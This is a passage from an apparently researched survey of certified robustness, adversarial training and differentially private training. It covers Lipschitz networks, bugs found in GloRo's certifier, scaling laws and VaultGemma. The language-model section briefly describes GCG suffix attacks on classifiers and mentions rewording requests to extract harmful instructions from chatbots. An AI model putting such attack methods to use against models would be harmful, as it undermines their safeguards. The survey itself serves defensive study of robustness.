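LiResNet also produced the first deterministic certificates for full-size ImageNet pictures. Besides the new block, it used a new loss, EMMA, which pushes against all rival classes at once. GloRo's loss mostly pushes against the closest rival, which keeps changing when there are many classes. Early in training on a 200-class dataset, the closest rival changed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of the pictures, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

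The first version of the paper reported 14.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 1, a figure reached by scaling 36/255 with the width of the picture, from 32 to 224 pixels. A later version reported 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy at 36/255, which is a much weaker requirement on the larger pictures because they have 49 times as many values as the 32-pixel ones. Certifying all 50,000 test pictures took less than a minute, about half the time smoothing needed for one picture in 2019.

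In 2025, BRONet raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 to 37.6%, with 86 million parameters. Its layer uses the formula W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, a reflection that flips the directions in V and leaves those perpendicular to them unchanged. This requires no iterative approximation, and V can be narrow, which saves memory. The layer added only half a point of accuracy, while a new loss added 1.3 points by putting less emphasis on images that already had wide margins, which left the network more capacity for the rest.

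LipNeXt came a year later and was more than ten times as large. Hu and colleagues trained separate models for the two radii.

| ImageNet model | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet with generated pictures | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
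| LipNeXt, 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 1, LipNeXt more than doubled LiResNet's clean accuracy. At a radius of 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of a BRONet less than a twentieth of its size. That BRONet was trained on two million extra generated images. LipNeXt used none on ImageNet, so its lead might grow with them.

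To test whether larger networks still did better, Hu and colleagues trained a series of 32-layer networks on 400 of the ImageNet classes. They widened the layers in four steps, roughly doubling the parameter count each time, from 64 million to a billion. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 24.5%, 26.2%, 28.2% and 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off.

Depth helped less. At a fixed width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 24.7% with 16, 26.2% with 32 and 26.9% with 64, and was 26.8% with 128. But the paper also lists the 128-layer network at 28.9% in a comparison of billion-parameter networks with different shapes, and does not explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, adding layers beyond 64 still helped. The best network in that comparison had 32 layers and reached 30.0%.

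Even with steady growth, LipNeXt remains far below smoothing's 54.3% at a radius of 1. Doubling it from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points there. At that rate, matching smoothing would take about 25 more doublings, so closing the gap will require more than a larger model.

Networks with a built-in sensitivity limit have scaled to full-size ImageNet and two billion parameters with the same deterministic guarantee as the small versions, but only in an architecture designed around that guarantee.

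### What extra data is worth

Larger networks help only if there is enough training data. On CIFAR-10, further increases in LipNeXt's size eventually raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, a form of overfitting. Training with images generated by a diffusion model largely solved this. With these images, a 512-million-parameter LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 36/255.

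Generated pictures improve certified accuracy by varying amounts. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) tested one, five and ten million of them on CIFAR-10. A LOT network reached 69.05% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, almost four points above the best earlier result. SortNet gained only 1.39 points at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, reaching 41.78%. A larger LiResNet gained more than eight points at 36/255, from 69.8% to 78.1%, with four million generated pictures.

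*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) suggests that adding generated pictures helps because they are easier to classify on average. A network with a sensitivity limit cannot fit every hard picture, and when a larger share are easy, training can do more to widen the network's gaps. Training on generated pictures alone made the results worse.

Brau and colleagues also cite a 2025 measurement by Prach and Lampert, who found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training data adds about 5% to certified accuracy. Adding four million pictures to the original 50,000 is more than six doublings, which at that rate would add about 30 points, well above LiResNet's gain. The rate must depend on the network, the radius or the kind of picture, and even at its best, each further gain takes twice as much new data as the last.

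### Flaws in the GloRo code

All of these certificates divide by L, so underestimating L makes the certified radii too large. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three exploitable flaws of this general sort in GloRo's published code.

The most serious flaw was a bug in the norm calculation for layers with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with no special robustness and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. The network's answers stayed the same, but the code computed far too small a constant and reported 98.42% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images.

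Another bug certified any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius. Someone who knew the weights could search for an input that made every score zero. The last flaw was that rounding turned the norms of layers with extremely small weights into zero.

Even bug-free code would have had a weakness, because GloRo estimates norms by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early always gives too small a norm. LiResNet also relies on power iteration. For example, a matrix that doubles one value and leaves another unchanged has a norm of 2. Starting from an equal mix of the two directions, power iteration gives 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997. Gram iteration, a newer method, approaches from above and gives 2.24, then 2.03, then 2.001 for the same matrix.

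Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. They wrote it in Dafny, a language whose tools check a program against a mathematical specification. On an MNIST network trained with GloRo's method, it certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original code. GloRo's figures for honestly trained networks are therefore probably close to correct, and the danger is in trusting a network from someone who could have tampered with it.

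The verified certifier itself works only at toy scale. It handles only fully connected ReLU layers without biases, and it took hours to compute tight bounds for a CIFAR-10 network with 1,536 hidden units. It can then certify each answer in about eight milliseconds. Nothing comparable exists for LipNeXt, whose certificates assume that L is exactly 1. If 16-bit rounding let each of 32 layers stretch its input by 0.1%, the true constant could be 1.03, and the stated radii would be about 3% too large. Computing upper bounds on the norms after training would correct for this.

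### Transformers

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because it averages the items in a sequence using weights computed from products of those same items. In the simplest version, each item is a single number, and item i gives item j a weight proportional to e raised to the power xᵢxⱼ. In the sequence 0, 10, −10, the first item gives all three equal weight, so its output is their average, 0. Increasing that item slightly shifts weight from −10 to 10 and moves the output 67 times as far as the item moved. If the other two items are 100 and −100, the factor is about 6,667. This factor grows without limit as those two items move further apart, so no single L works for every input.

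Researchers have modified attention to limit its sensitivity, for example by basing the weights on distances instead of dot products. The resulting bounds have been loose. In their LiResNet work, Hu and colleagues certified fewer images with vision transformers that used sensitivity-limited attention than with convolutional networks. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

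In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) went further with language models. They removed the normalisation layers, scaled down the dot products inside attention, and capped the norm of the weight matrices after every training step. Each layer's output is a weighted average of its input and a newly computed part, with most of the weight on the input, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 if the new part's is. They also trained with Muon, an algorithm whose updates have a known maximum norm, which makes the caps easier to enforce.

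A transformer with two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, kept its sensitivity bound below 2 and predicted the next character correctly 60% of the time. Its loss was lower than a standard small model's, although that model may have been poorly tuned. In a transformer with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text, limiting sensitivity severely reduced performance.

| 145-million-parameter model | Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Next-token accuracy |
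|---|---|---|
| Norms capped at 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Norms capped at 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Norms capped at 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Standard model | none | 39.4% |

The model that matched the standard one also needed four times as much training text, and its sensitivity bound is too large to be useful as a certificate. The bound is large for the same reason as in the example of ten layers with norm 2, but this model has larger norms and more layers. Its true sensitivity is probably much lower than the bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the capped model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model.

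Capping did have one practical benefit, stable training. Newhouse and colleagues' capped models trained without the normalisation layers that transformers usually need, while the same architecture without caps broke down during training.

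## Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks a network throughout training with pictures altered to cause mistakes, and adjusts the weights until the network classifies them correctly. Unlike computed bounds and sensitivity limits, it doesn't restrict the functions the network can compute. It works with any architecture that has usable gradients, including transformers, but it doesn't prove anything about the trained network.

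### The min-max objective

The standard form of the method comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a picture, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and δ is any change within the perturbation radius. The inner step searches for the change to each picture that most increases the loss, and the outer step trains the network on the changed pictures.

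Solving the inner step exactly would take far too long, so an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. PGD starts from a random change within the radius and repeats

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient of L), −ε, ε)

Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and clipping keeps the total change to each value within ε. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value that starts unchanged and always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps.

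An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε, which can fail badly when the loss is curved. Suppose ε = 1 and the loss is 1 − (δ − 0.3)² for δ between −1 and 1. At δ = 0 the loss is 0.91 and increases with δ, so the attack jumps to δ = 1, where the loss is 0.51. An attack that takes many small steps stops near δ = 0.3, where the loss peaks at 1.

Danskin's theorem shows that training on the worst input lowers the worst-case loss for smooth functions. Networks with ReLUs are not smooth, and PGD only approximates the worst input, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss still fell steadily.

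The result is still only empirical because, as Brau and colleagues point out, training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD might miss by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The final losses were all close together, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. However, there could still be rare points where the loss is much higher.

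### What a training step costs

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured training compute in forward passes, where one pass is one run of the network on a picture. An ordinary training step takes about three passes, one to get the answer and about two to work out how to change the weights. In their version of adversarial training, ten PGD steps take 20 passes, and running the unaltered picture for the attack takes one more. The training loss compares the network's outputs on the altered and unaltered pictures, which takes two passes, and updating the weights takes about four more. The total is 27 passes, nine times as many as an ordinary step.

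Adversarial training multiplies the compute needed to train a network by a factor that depends on the number of attack steps, not on the size of the network. In practice, the total increase is larger because adversarial training also requires more data and parameters than normal training.

### Why MNIST was a poor guide

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly. Their strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts within a radius of 0.3, reduced its accuracy to 89.3%. On CIFAR-10, their best network had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images but only 45.8% under a 20-step attack with a radius of 8/255. They expected larger networks to close the gap and wrote that robust models "may be within current reach".

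The MNIST radius was almost ten times the CIFAR-10 radius, but this exaggerates the strength of the digit result because most pixels in an MNIST digit are nearly black or nearly white. At a radius of 0.3, a black pixel can rise to at most 0.3 and a white one can fall to no less than 0.7, so a network that first rounds every value to 0 or 1 removes almost the whole attack. Colour photographs use the full range of brightness, so this kind of rounding does not work on CIFAR-10.

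MNIST is so easy that interval training later certified 91.95% of digits at the same radius, more than Mądry and colleagues' network classified correctly under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracy given in earlier sections, 41.78%, is still below the accuracy their 2017 network achieved under attack.

Weak attacks could also make a poor defence look good on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by just over 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniform grey square, so true robust accuracy at a radius of 0.7 can't be much better than guessing.

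On MNIST, networks needed more capacity to be robust than to be accurate, and this carried over to CIFAR-10. Very small MNIST networks trained against PGD attacks gave the same answer for every digit, although ordinary training of the same networks worked well. Larger networks learned to resist the attack.

### Defences that fell to better attacks

Papers on many other defences reported good results at the time. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that were supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they hid the slope that attacks follow but left the adversarial examples in place. Biggio and colleagues had run into the same problem with flat scores in their PDF experiments.

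For example, a defence might clean up a picture with an operation such as rounding, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran such defences normally in the forward direction, but computed the gradient as if the clean-up step had left the picture unchanged. For defences that altered the picture randomly, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Four of the defences, tested without added adversarial training, dropped to 0% accuracy.

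Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy. The ninth defence, a variant of adversarial training, kept 15% at about half the radius.

These defences failed at the size their designers had used because the original attacks were too weak, not because the test cases were small. Two of the seven had been tested on ImageNet, and both fell to 0% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that anyone can check at any size. One is that a single-step attack succeeds more often than a repeated one. Another is that an attack with no limit on how much it can change a picture still fails on some pictures, even though it could replace them entirely.

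### From ImageNet to web-scale data

Experiments on ImageNet had shown the weakness of single-step training before Mądry and colleagues' paper appeared. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used 50 machines to train a standard ImageNet classifier on single-step attacks. Its accuracy under a single-step attack with a radius of 8/255 was 74.5%, compared with 27.2% for an ordinary network, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than a percentage point. Under a multi-step attack at the same radius, its accuracy was only 3.0%. Training on multi-step attacks brought no benefit, and they suggested that much larger models might be needed for it to help.

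"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" reported label leaking, in which an adversarially trained network becomes more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones. A single-step attack that uses the correct label leaves a simple pattern in the picture, and the network learned to read the label from that pattern. An earlier MNIST network showed the same effect on only 79 of 10,000 digits, too few for anyone to have noticed.

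*Adversarial Logit Pairing* describes the first use of multi-step training on ImageNet, in 2018, on 53 machines. Later that year, in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) used 128 graphics processors to train against 30-step attacks, which took 52 hours for a 152-layer network. With extra layers to suppress internal noise, the network had an accuracy of 55.7% under a 10-step attack and 42.6% under a 2,000-step attack, both at a radius of 16 brightness steps. The attacks had to produce one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, so these figures are higher than they would be in later tests.

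Several groups tried to reduce the computation adversarial training requires, for instance by reusing gradients from one step in the next. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) note that most of this work used smaller networks and datasets. They did most of their training on shrunken images with one or two attack steps, then trained briefly on full-size images with three. In a trial, shrinking the images to a quarter of their area cut computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by two points.

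The savings made it possible to vary network size and data separately. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are increasing sizes of the same vision transformer. The accuracies are measured under a 20-step attack with a radius of 4/255.

| Network | Distinct training pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 1.3 million | 53.0% |
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 55.0% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 million | 54.8% |
| ViT-L | about 13 million | 58.3% |
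| ViT-H | about 13 million | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | about 400 million | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | about 1.3 billion | 68.2% |

Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H gained 2.2 points with 13 million images but nothing with 1.3 million. Models given the larger datasets were also trained for longer. When Wang and colleagues gave ViT-L the 13 million images without lengthening the training, it reached 56.1%, so about two thirds of the 3.3 points it gained with both changes came from the longer training.

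Their largest network had a billion parameters. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the standard test. The previous best was 59.6%, from a network that took about one-fifteenth as much computation. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later reported 71.54% on ImageNet with the help of generated images. If both papers used the same radius, that is a gain of about half a point in almost two years.

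Adversarial training has partly scaled. It works on full-size photographs and at a billion parameters without a special architecture, and the evidence is still empirical, as it was in 2017. But the usual perturbation radius for ImageNet, 4/255, is half the one for CIFAR-10, which keeps the method out of the top category. The classification is close because Xie and colleagues trained at a larger radius on ImageNet, though they tested against a kind of attack that is easier to resist.

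### How far the CIFAR-10 curve can be trusted

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adversarial attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255 rose from 45.8% in 2017 to 73.71% in 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues reached the 2024 figure by training a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million mostly synthetic images. The training run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the images are only 32 × 32 pixels.

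To find out what further computation would buy, they trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated pictures. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of pictures. The first two terms shrink slowly as these grow. Making the network ten times larger reduces the first term by only about 42%. The last term, E, is constant. Its estimated value is 0.48 for generated pictures of perfect quality, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90% on a straight line fitted to the results. Getting close to that accuracy would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time.

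The formula is useful within the range tested. It predicted the results for pictures from two generators left out of the fit. It also suggested that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too little data. A network with 79 million parameters, chosen using the formula, beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by about a point with the same training computation.

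The 10³⁰ figure lies far outside that range. According to the formula, the best use of that much computation would be to train a network of about three trillion parameters on 45 trillion pictures. That is about 9,000 times the largest network in the fit and 450,000 times the largest dataset. A small error in either exponent would change the answer greatly.

The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. A second formula gives an E of 0.52, which converts to about 87%. With pictures from one of the best real generators instead of perfect pictures, the first formula levels off near 84%. The paper's simplest method, which fits a curve with no built-in floor, predicts a loss of 0.50 for that same generator at 10²⁵ operations. This is below the first formula's floor of 0.56. The data show that progress is slow and takes a lot of compute, but they don't establish where it stops.

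Bartoldson and colleagues looked for other evidence of a limit by having three members of their team classify the 2,629 altered test pictures that had fooled their best network. The three classified about 64% correctly on average. If people classified all the other test pictures correctly, human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The team judged that 727 of the altered pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some of these clearly seemed to show a different one. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's score to 79.49%.

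Three colleagues are a small sample, and the attacks were designed to fool the network, not them. Still, the pictures show that changes within a radius of 8/255 can sometimes alter what a small picture depicts, so 100% is the wrong target for this test.

In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether generated training pictures resemble the test pictures closely enough to inflate recent record scores on RobustBench, the public ranking of robust models. If so, some of the gain since 2017 would not carry over to new photographs.

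### Language models

An attacker can't change a word by a small numerical amount, as they can a pixel, so attacks on language models usually add or replace tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a 2024 report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, studies Pythia models with about 7 million to 1 billion parameters. The researchers turned them into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam or judging whether film reviews are positive. The attacker could append ten tokens to each text. The main attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), repeatedly replaces one of those tokens using the model's gradients.

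Increasing model size alone improved resistance to GCG only slightly on average, and on the film-review task a larger model twice did worse than the next smaller one. Starting from a slightly earlier checkpoint or changing the random seed could affect resistance more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

Size seems to help more against cruder attacks on image models. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models on pictures with visible changes, such as geometric masks, made without access to the model's gradients. Average attack success fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so the effects of size and data are hard to separate.

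Adversarial training produced a much clearer trend in the language models. FAR.AI's researchers began with 2,000 clean texts and added 200 attacked ones in each round. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become robust and levelled off at lower attack success rates. But each round takes more computation for a larger model, and the experiments did not show that larger models end up more robust for the same total computation. Their advantage matters most when attacked examples are scarce, for instance when people have to write them by hand.

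Some of the robustness carried over to stronger attacks. The researchers trained models against 10 rounds of GCG on film reviews, then tested them against 30 rounds. The attack succeeded about half the time on smaller models, but less than 20% of the time on larger ones. Training against random tokens also gave some protection against GCG, but only in the larger models.

Attackers can also use more computation. According to Zimmerli and colleagues' summary of later work on language models, extra computation currently helps the attacker more than the defender when model size is fixed. Larger models benefit more from computation spent on defence, which might eventually reverse this. In image classification, the ImageNet network of Xie and colleagues lost 13 percentage points of accuracy when the attack was lengthened from 10 steps to 2,000, with the network and perturbation radius unchanged.

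The FAR.AI experiments used models that are small by 2026 standards, and classifying spam is a task with clear right answers. Someone trying to get harmful instructions out of a chatbot can reword the whole request, and training a model to resist ten appended tokens may do little to protect against that.

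## Training with differential privacy

Differentially private training is about as flexible as adversarial training, but it provably limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. This matters because language models can memorise passages of their training text, and attackers have extracted such passages. The proof does not cover the inputs given to the trained model.

### The privacy budget

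Differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, adding or removing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small extra probability δ. Here ε is a privacy budget. It has nothing to do with the perturbation radius, for which earlier sections used the same letter. (The first smoothing certificates for ImageNet borrowed this definition.)

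Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, after studying the model the attacker can be at most 73% sure that it was if ε = 1, 88% if ε = 2 and 99.97% if ε = 8. These limits hold even if the attacker has the model's weights, unlimited computing power and every other training record. An ε of 8, which is common in this field, is therefore a weak guarantee against someone who only wants to know whether a record was included. Reconstructing a whole record is harder, and *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which values of ε above 1,000 still protected against it.

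### Clipping and noise

The standard method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, made it practical for neural networks. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of about B examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example, and shorten any that is longer than the clipping norm C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
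3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each entry of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
4. Divide by B and update the weights.

One example can change the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size. The proof relies on no other facts about the network, so it covers any architecture that processes each example separately. Batch normalisation, a common layer that mixes information across a batch, has to be removed.

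Each step uses up some of the budget, and training has to stop when it runs out. A program called a privacy accountant tracks the total used. Abadi and colleagues proved that ε grows roughly in proportion to q√T/σ, where q is the share of the data in each batch and T is the number of steps. With q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, 10,000 steps bring ε to 1.26, and four times as many steps roughly double it, to 2.55. The best earlier analysis gave 9.34 for the 10,000-step run.

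### Noise and the number of parameters

The added noise has a length of about σC√p, where σ is the noise multiplier, C is the maximum length of a clipped gradient, and p is the number of parameters. With σ = 1 and a million parameters, that is about 1,000C. The sum of 1,000 clipped gradients can be that long only if they all point the same way. If their directions are unrelated, the sum is only about 32C. With a billion parameters, the noise grows to about 32,000C, but the sum of the gradients is still at most 1,000C.

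*Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) says this argument led many researchers to expect poor results from large networks. Some designed small models instead, and others looked for ways to update fewer dimensions. Theory seemed to support them, because for convex problems (roughly, those whose loss has a single valley) the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

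Comparing the length of the noise with the length of the summed gradient exaggerates the harm. The noise is spread evenly over a million directions, so its typical size in any one of them is C. If the gradients add up to 300C in a useful direction, the noise changes progress in that direction by about a third of one per cent. The rest of the noise moves the weights in other directions, which does damage only if the loss depends on those directions.

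Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* that, for convex problems, the error need not grow with the number of parameters if the gradients lie mostly in a few directions. They also measured gradients while fine-tuning language models and found that these lay mostly in a few directions. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem offers a likely explanation for language models but not a proof.

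Larger batches help more directly. The noise in step 3 does not depend on the batch size, so with the same σ, 100,000 examples can contribute a hundred times as much as 1,000. A larger batch uses the privacy budget faster and so needs a larger σ, but for a fixed number of steps the noise still shrinks relative to the batch, up to a point. The main drawback is the extra computation.

### From digits to photographs

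On MNIST, Abadi and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden units to 97% accuracy at ε = 8 and 90% at ε = 0.5. Adding hidden units increased the noise but did not lower accuracy, which they called "quite encouraging". For CIFAR-10, they reused convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset that they treated as public, so pretraining on public data was part of the method from the start.

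Progress was then slow. By 2020, the best private CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch had reached 66.2% accuracy at ε = 7.53. Tramèr and Boneh's *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) reached 69.3% at ε = 3 by training a small network on handcrafted features, computed by fixed formulas that pick out things like edges.

Their experiments also gave evidence against the dimension argument. On MNIST, their linear model had 40,000 parameters and outperformed a network with 26,000. On CIFAR-10, cutting the ordinary network from 551,000 parameters to 168,000 made little difference. They attributed the problem to slow learning, because noise forces training to take small steps, networks that start from raw pixels learn slowly with small steps, and the privacy budget limits the number of steps. Networks trained from scratch needed about ten times as much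 private data to outperform the handcrafted features. Features learned from public photographs also outperformed them, without extra private data.

De and colleagues then substantially improved accuracy with ordinary tuning that earlier work had lacked. At ε = 8, their 40-layer network initially classified 50.8% of held-out CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Replacing batch normalisation with a version that treats each picture separately raised this to 66.3%, and increasing the batch from 256 to 4,096 raised it to 70.0%. Averaging the gradients of 16 altered copies of each picture before clipping added another seven points. This uses no extra privacy budget, because each picture still contributes a single clipped gradient. With further changes and a still larger batch, test accuracy reached 81.4%.

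| Task and starting point | ε | Private accuracy | Same setup without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, from scratch, 2016 | 8 | 97% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, layers from CIFAR-100, 2016 | 8 | 73% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, features from unlabelled ImageNet, 2020 | 2 | 92.7% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch, 2022 | 8 | 81.4% | over 95% |
| ImageNet, from scratch, 2022 | 8 | 32.4% | – |
| ImageNet, pretrained on 4 billion pictures, 2022 | 8 | 86.7% | 88.5% |

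Training with differential privacy lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than two percentage points when the model was pretrained. A model trained privately from scratch reached 32.4% accuracy, a large improvement on the previous 6.9% but still too low for most uses.

The 2022 results are still the standard comparison for CIFAR-10. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96% accuracy at ε = 1, against 56.4% for DP-SGD. However, its method protects the images but not their labels, which is a weaker guarantee.

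### Fine-tuning language models

Memory became a problem when DP-SGD was applied to language models, because it needs the length of every example's gradient and storing those gradients separately takes a lot of space. For GPT-2 (2019), ten examples take about 1.5 gigabytes for the word-embedding layer alone. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) describes "ghost clipping", which avoids this storage. In each linear layer, an example's gradient is the product of two tables that training computes anyway, and ghost clipping calculates the gradient's length from those tables without forming the product. This requires one extra backward pass through the network and almost no extra memory.

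"Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners" reports results from fine-tuning several sizes of GPT-2 and of RoBERTa, a model for classifying text. The larger models did better at the same privacy budget. On a task that turns tables of restaurant facts into sentences, the smallest GPT-2 scored 63.2 on a measure of overlap with human-written text at a budget of ε = 8, against 69.5 without privacy. A model trained privately from scratch scored 24.2. Updating only about 150,000 of the 125 million parameters gave 63.4, almost no improvement over updating all of them.

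*Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) reports a similarly modest loss of accuracy. At ε = 6.7, a small RoBERTa scored about 84.5% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, against 87.6% without differential privacy.

### Scaling laws and VaultGemma

McKenna and colleagues trained text models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels to find out what private training from scratch would require. They fitted the loss as a function of model size, number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, whereas the best size for ordinary training is about 10 billion. Private training with privacy budgets between 1 and 10 typically needs 1,000 to 100,000 tokens of text per parameter, compared with about 20 for ordinary training.

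Extra computation also stops helping eventually. With one text sequence from each of 100 million people and a privacy budget of ε = 1, the loss levels off at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Lowering it further takes data from more people or a larger privacy budget. McKenna and colleagues estimated that a billion-parameter model could use data from a billion people, a privacy budget of about 10, and 10²³ operations.

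Google trained such a model, VaultGemma, in 2025. It has a billion parameters and was trained from scratch on the 13-trillion-token dataset used for Gemma 2. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues report in *VaultGemma* (2025) that its guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each of the 100,000 steps used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with a noise multiplier of 0.614. The noise therefore had a length of about 19,000C, while the batch could contribute up to 518,000C, or 27 times as much. In total the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter. Its final loss was within 1% of the scaling laws' prediction.

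| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) put the gap at roughly five years of progress in ordinary training. Privacy may not account for all of it, because Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of text written by the same three models. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, Gemma 3 50.4% and GPT-2 39.1%.

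Training with differential privacy has scaled to a billion parameters, with the same kind of guarantee as in 2016. The billion-parameter model is a largely standard transformer, and its privacy budget is tighter than in many of the small demonstrations. Training this way lowers the quality of the model and takes more data and computation.

*Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (January 2026) credited the VaultGemma team with the first billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. That paper and several others from 2026 are about fine-tuning existing models rather than training a larger private one. Memory is still a constraint for smaller groups. For *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned only the last two layers and the output layer of a 355-million-parameter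 GPT-2 because their graphics processors lacked the memory to train more.

### What counts as one record

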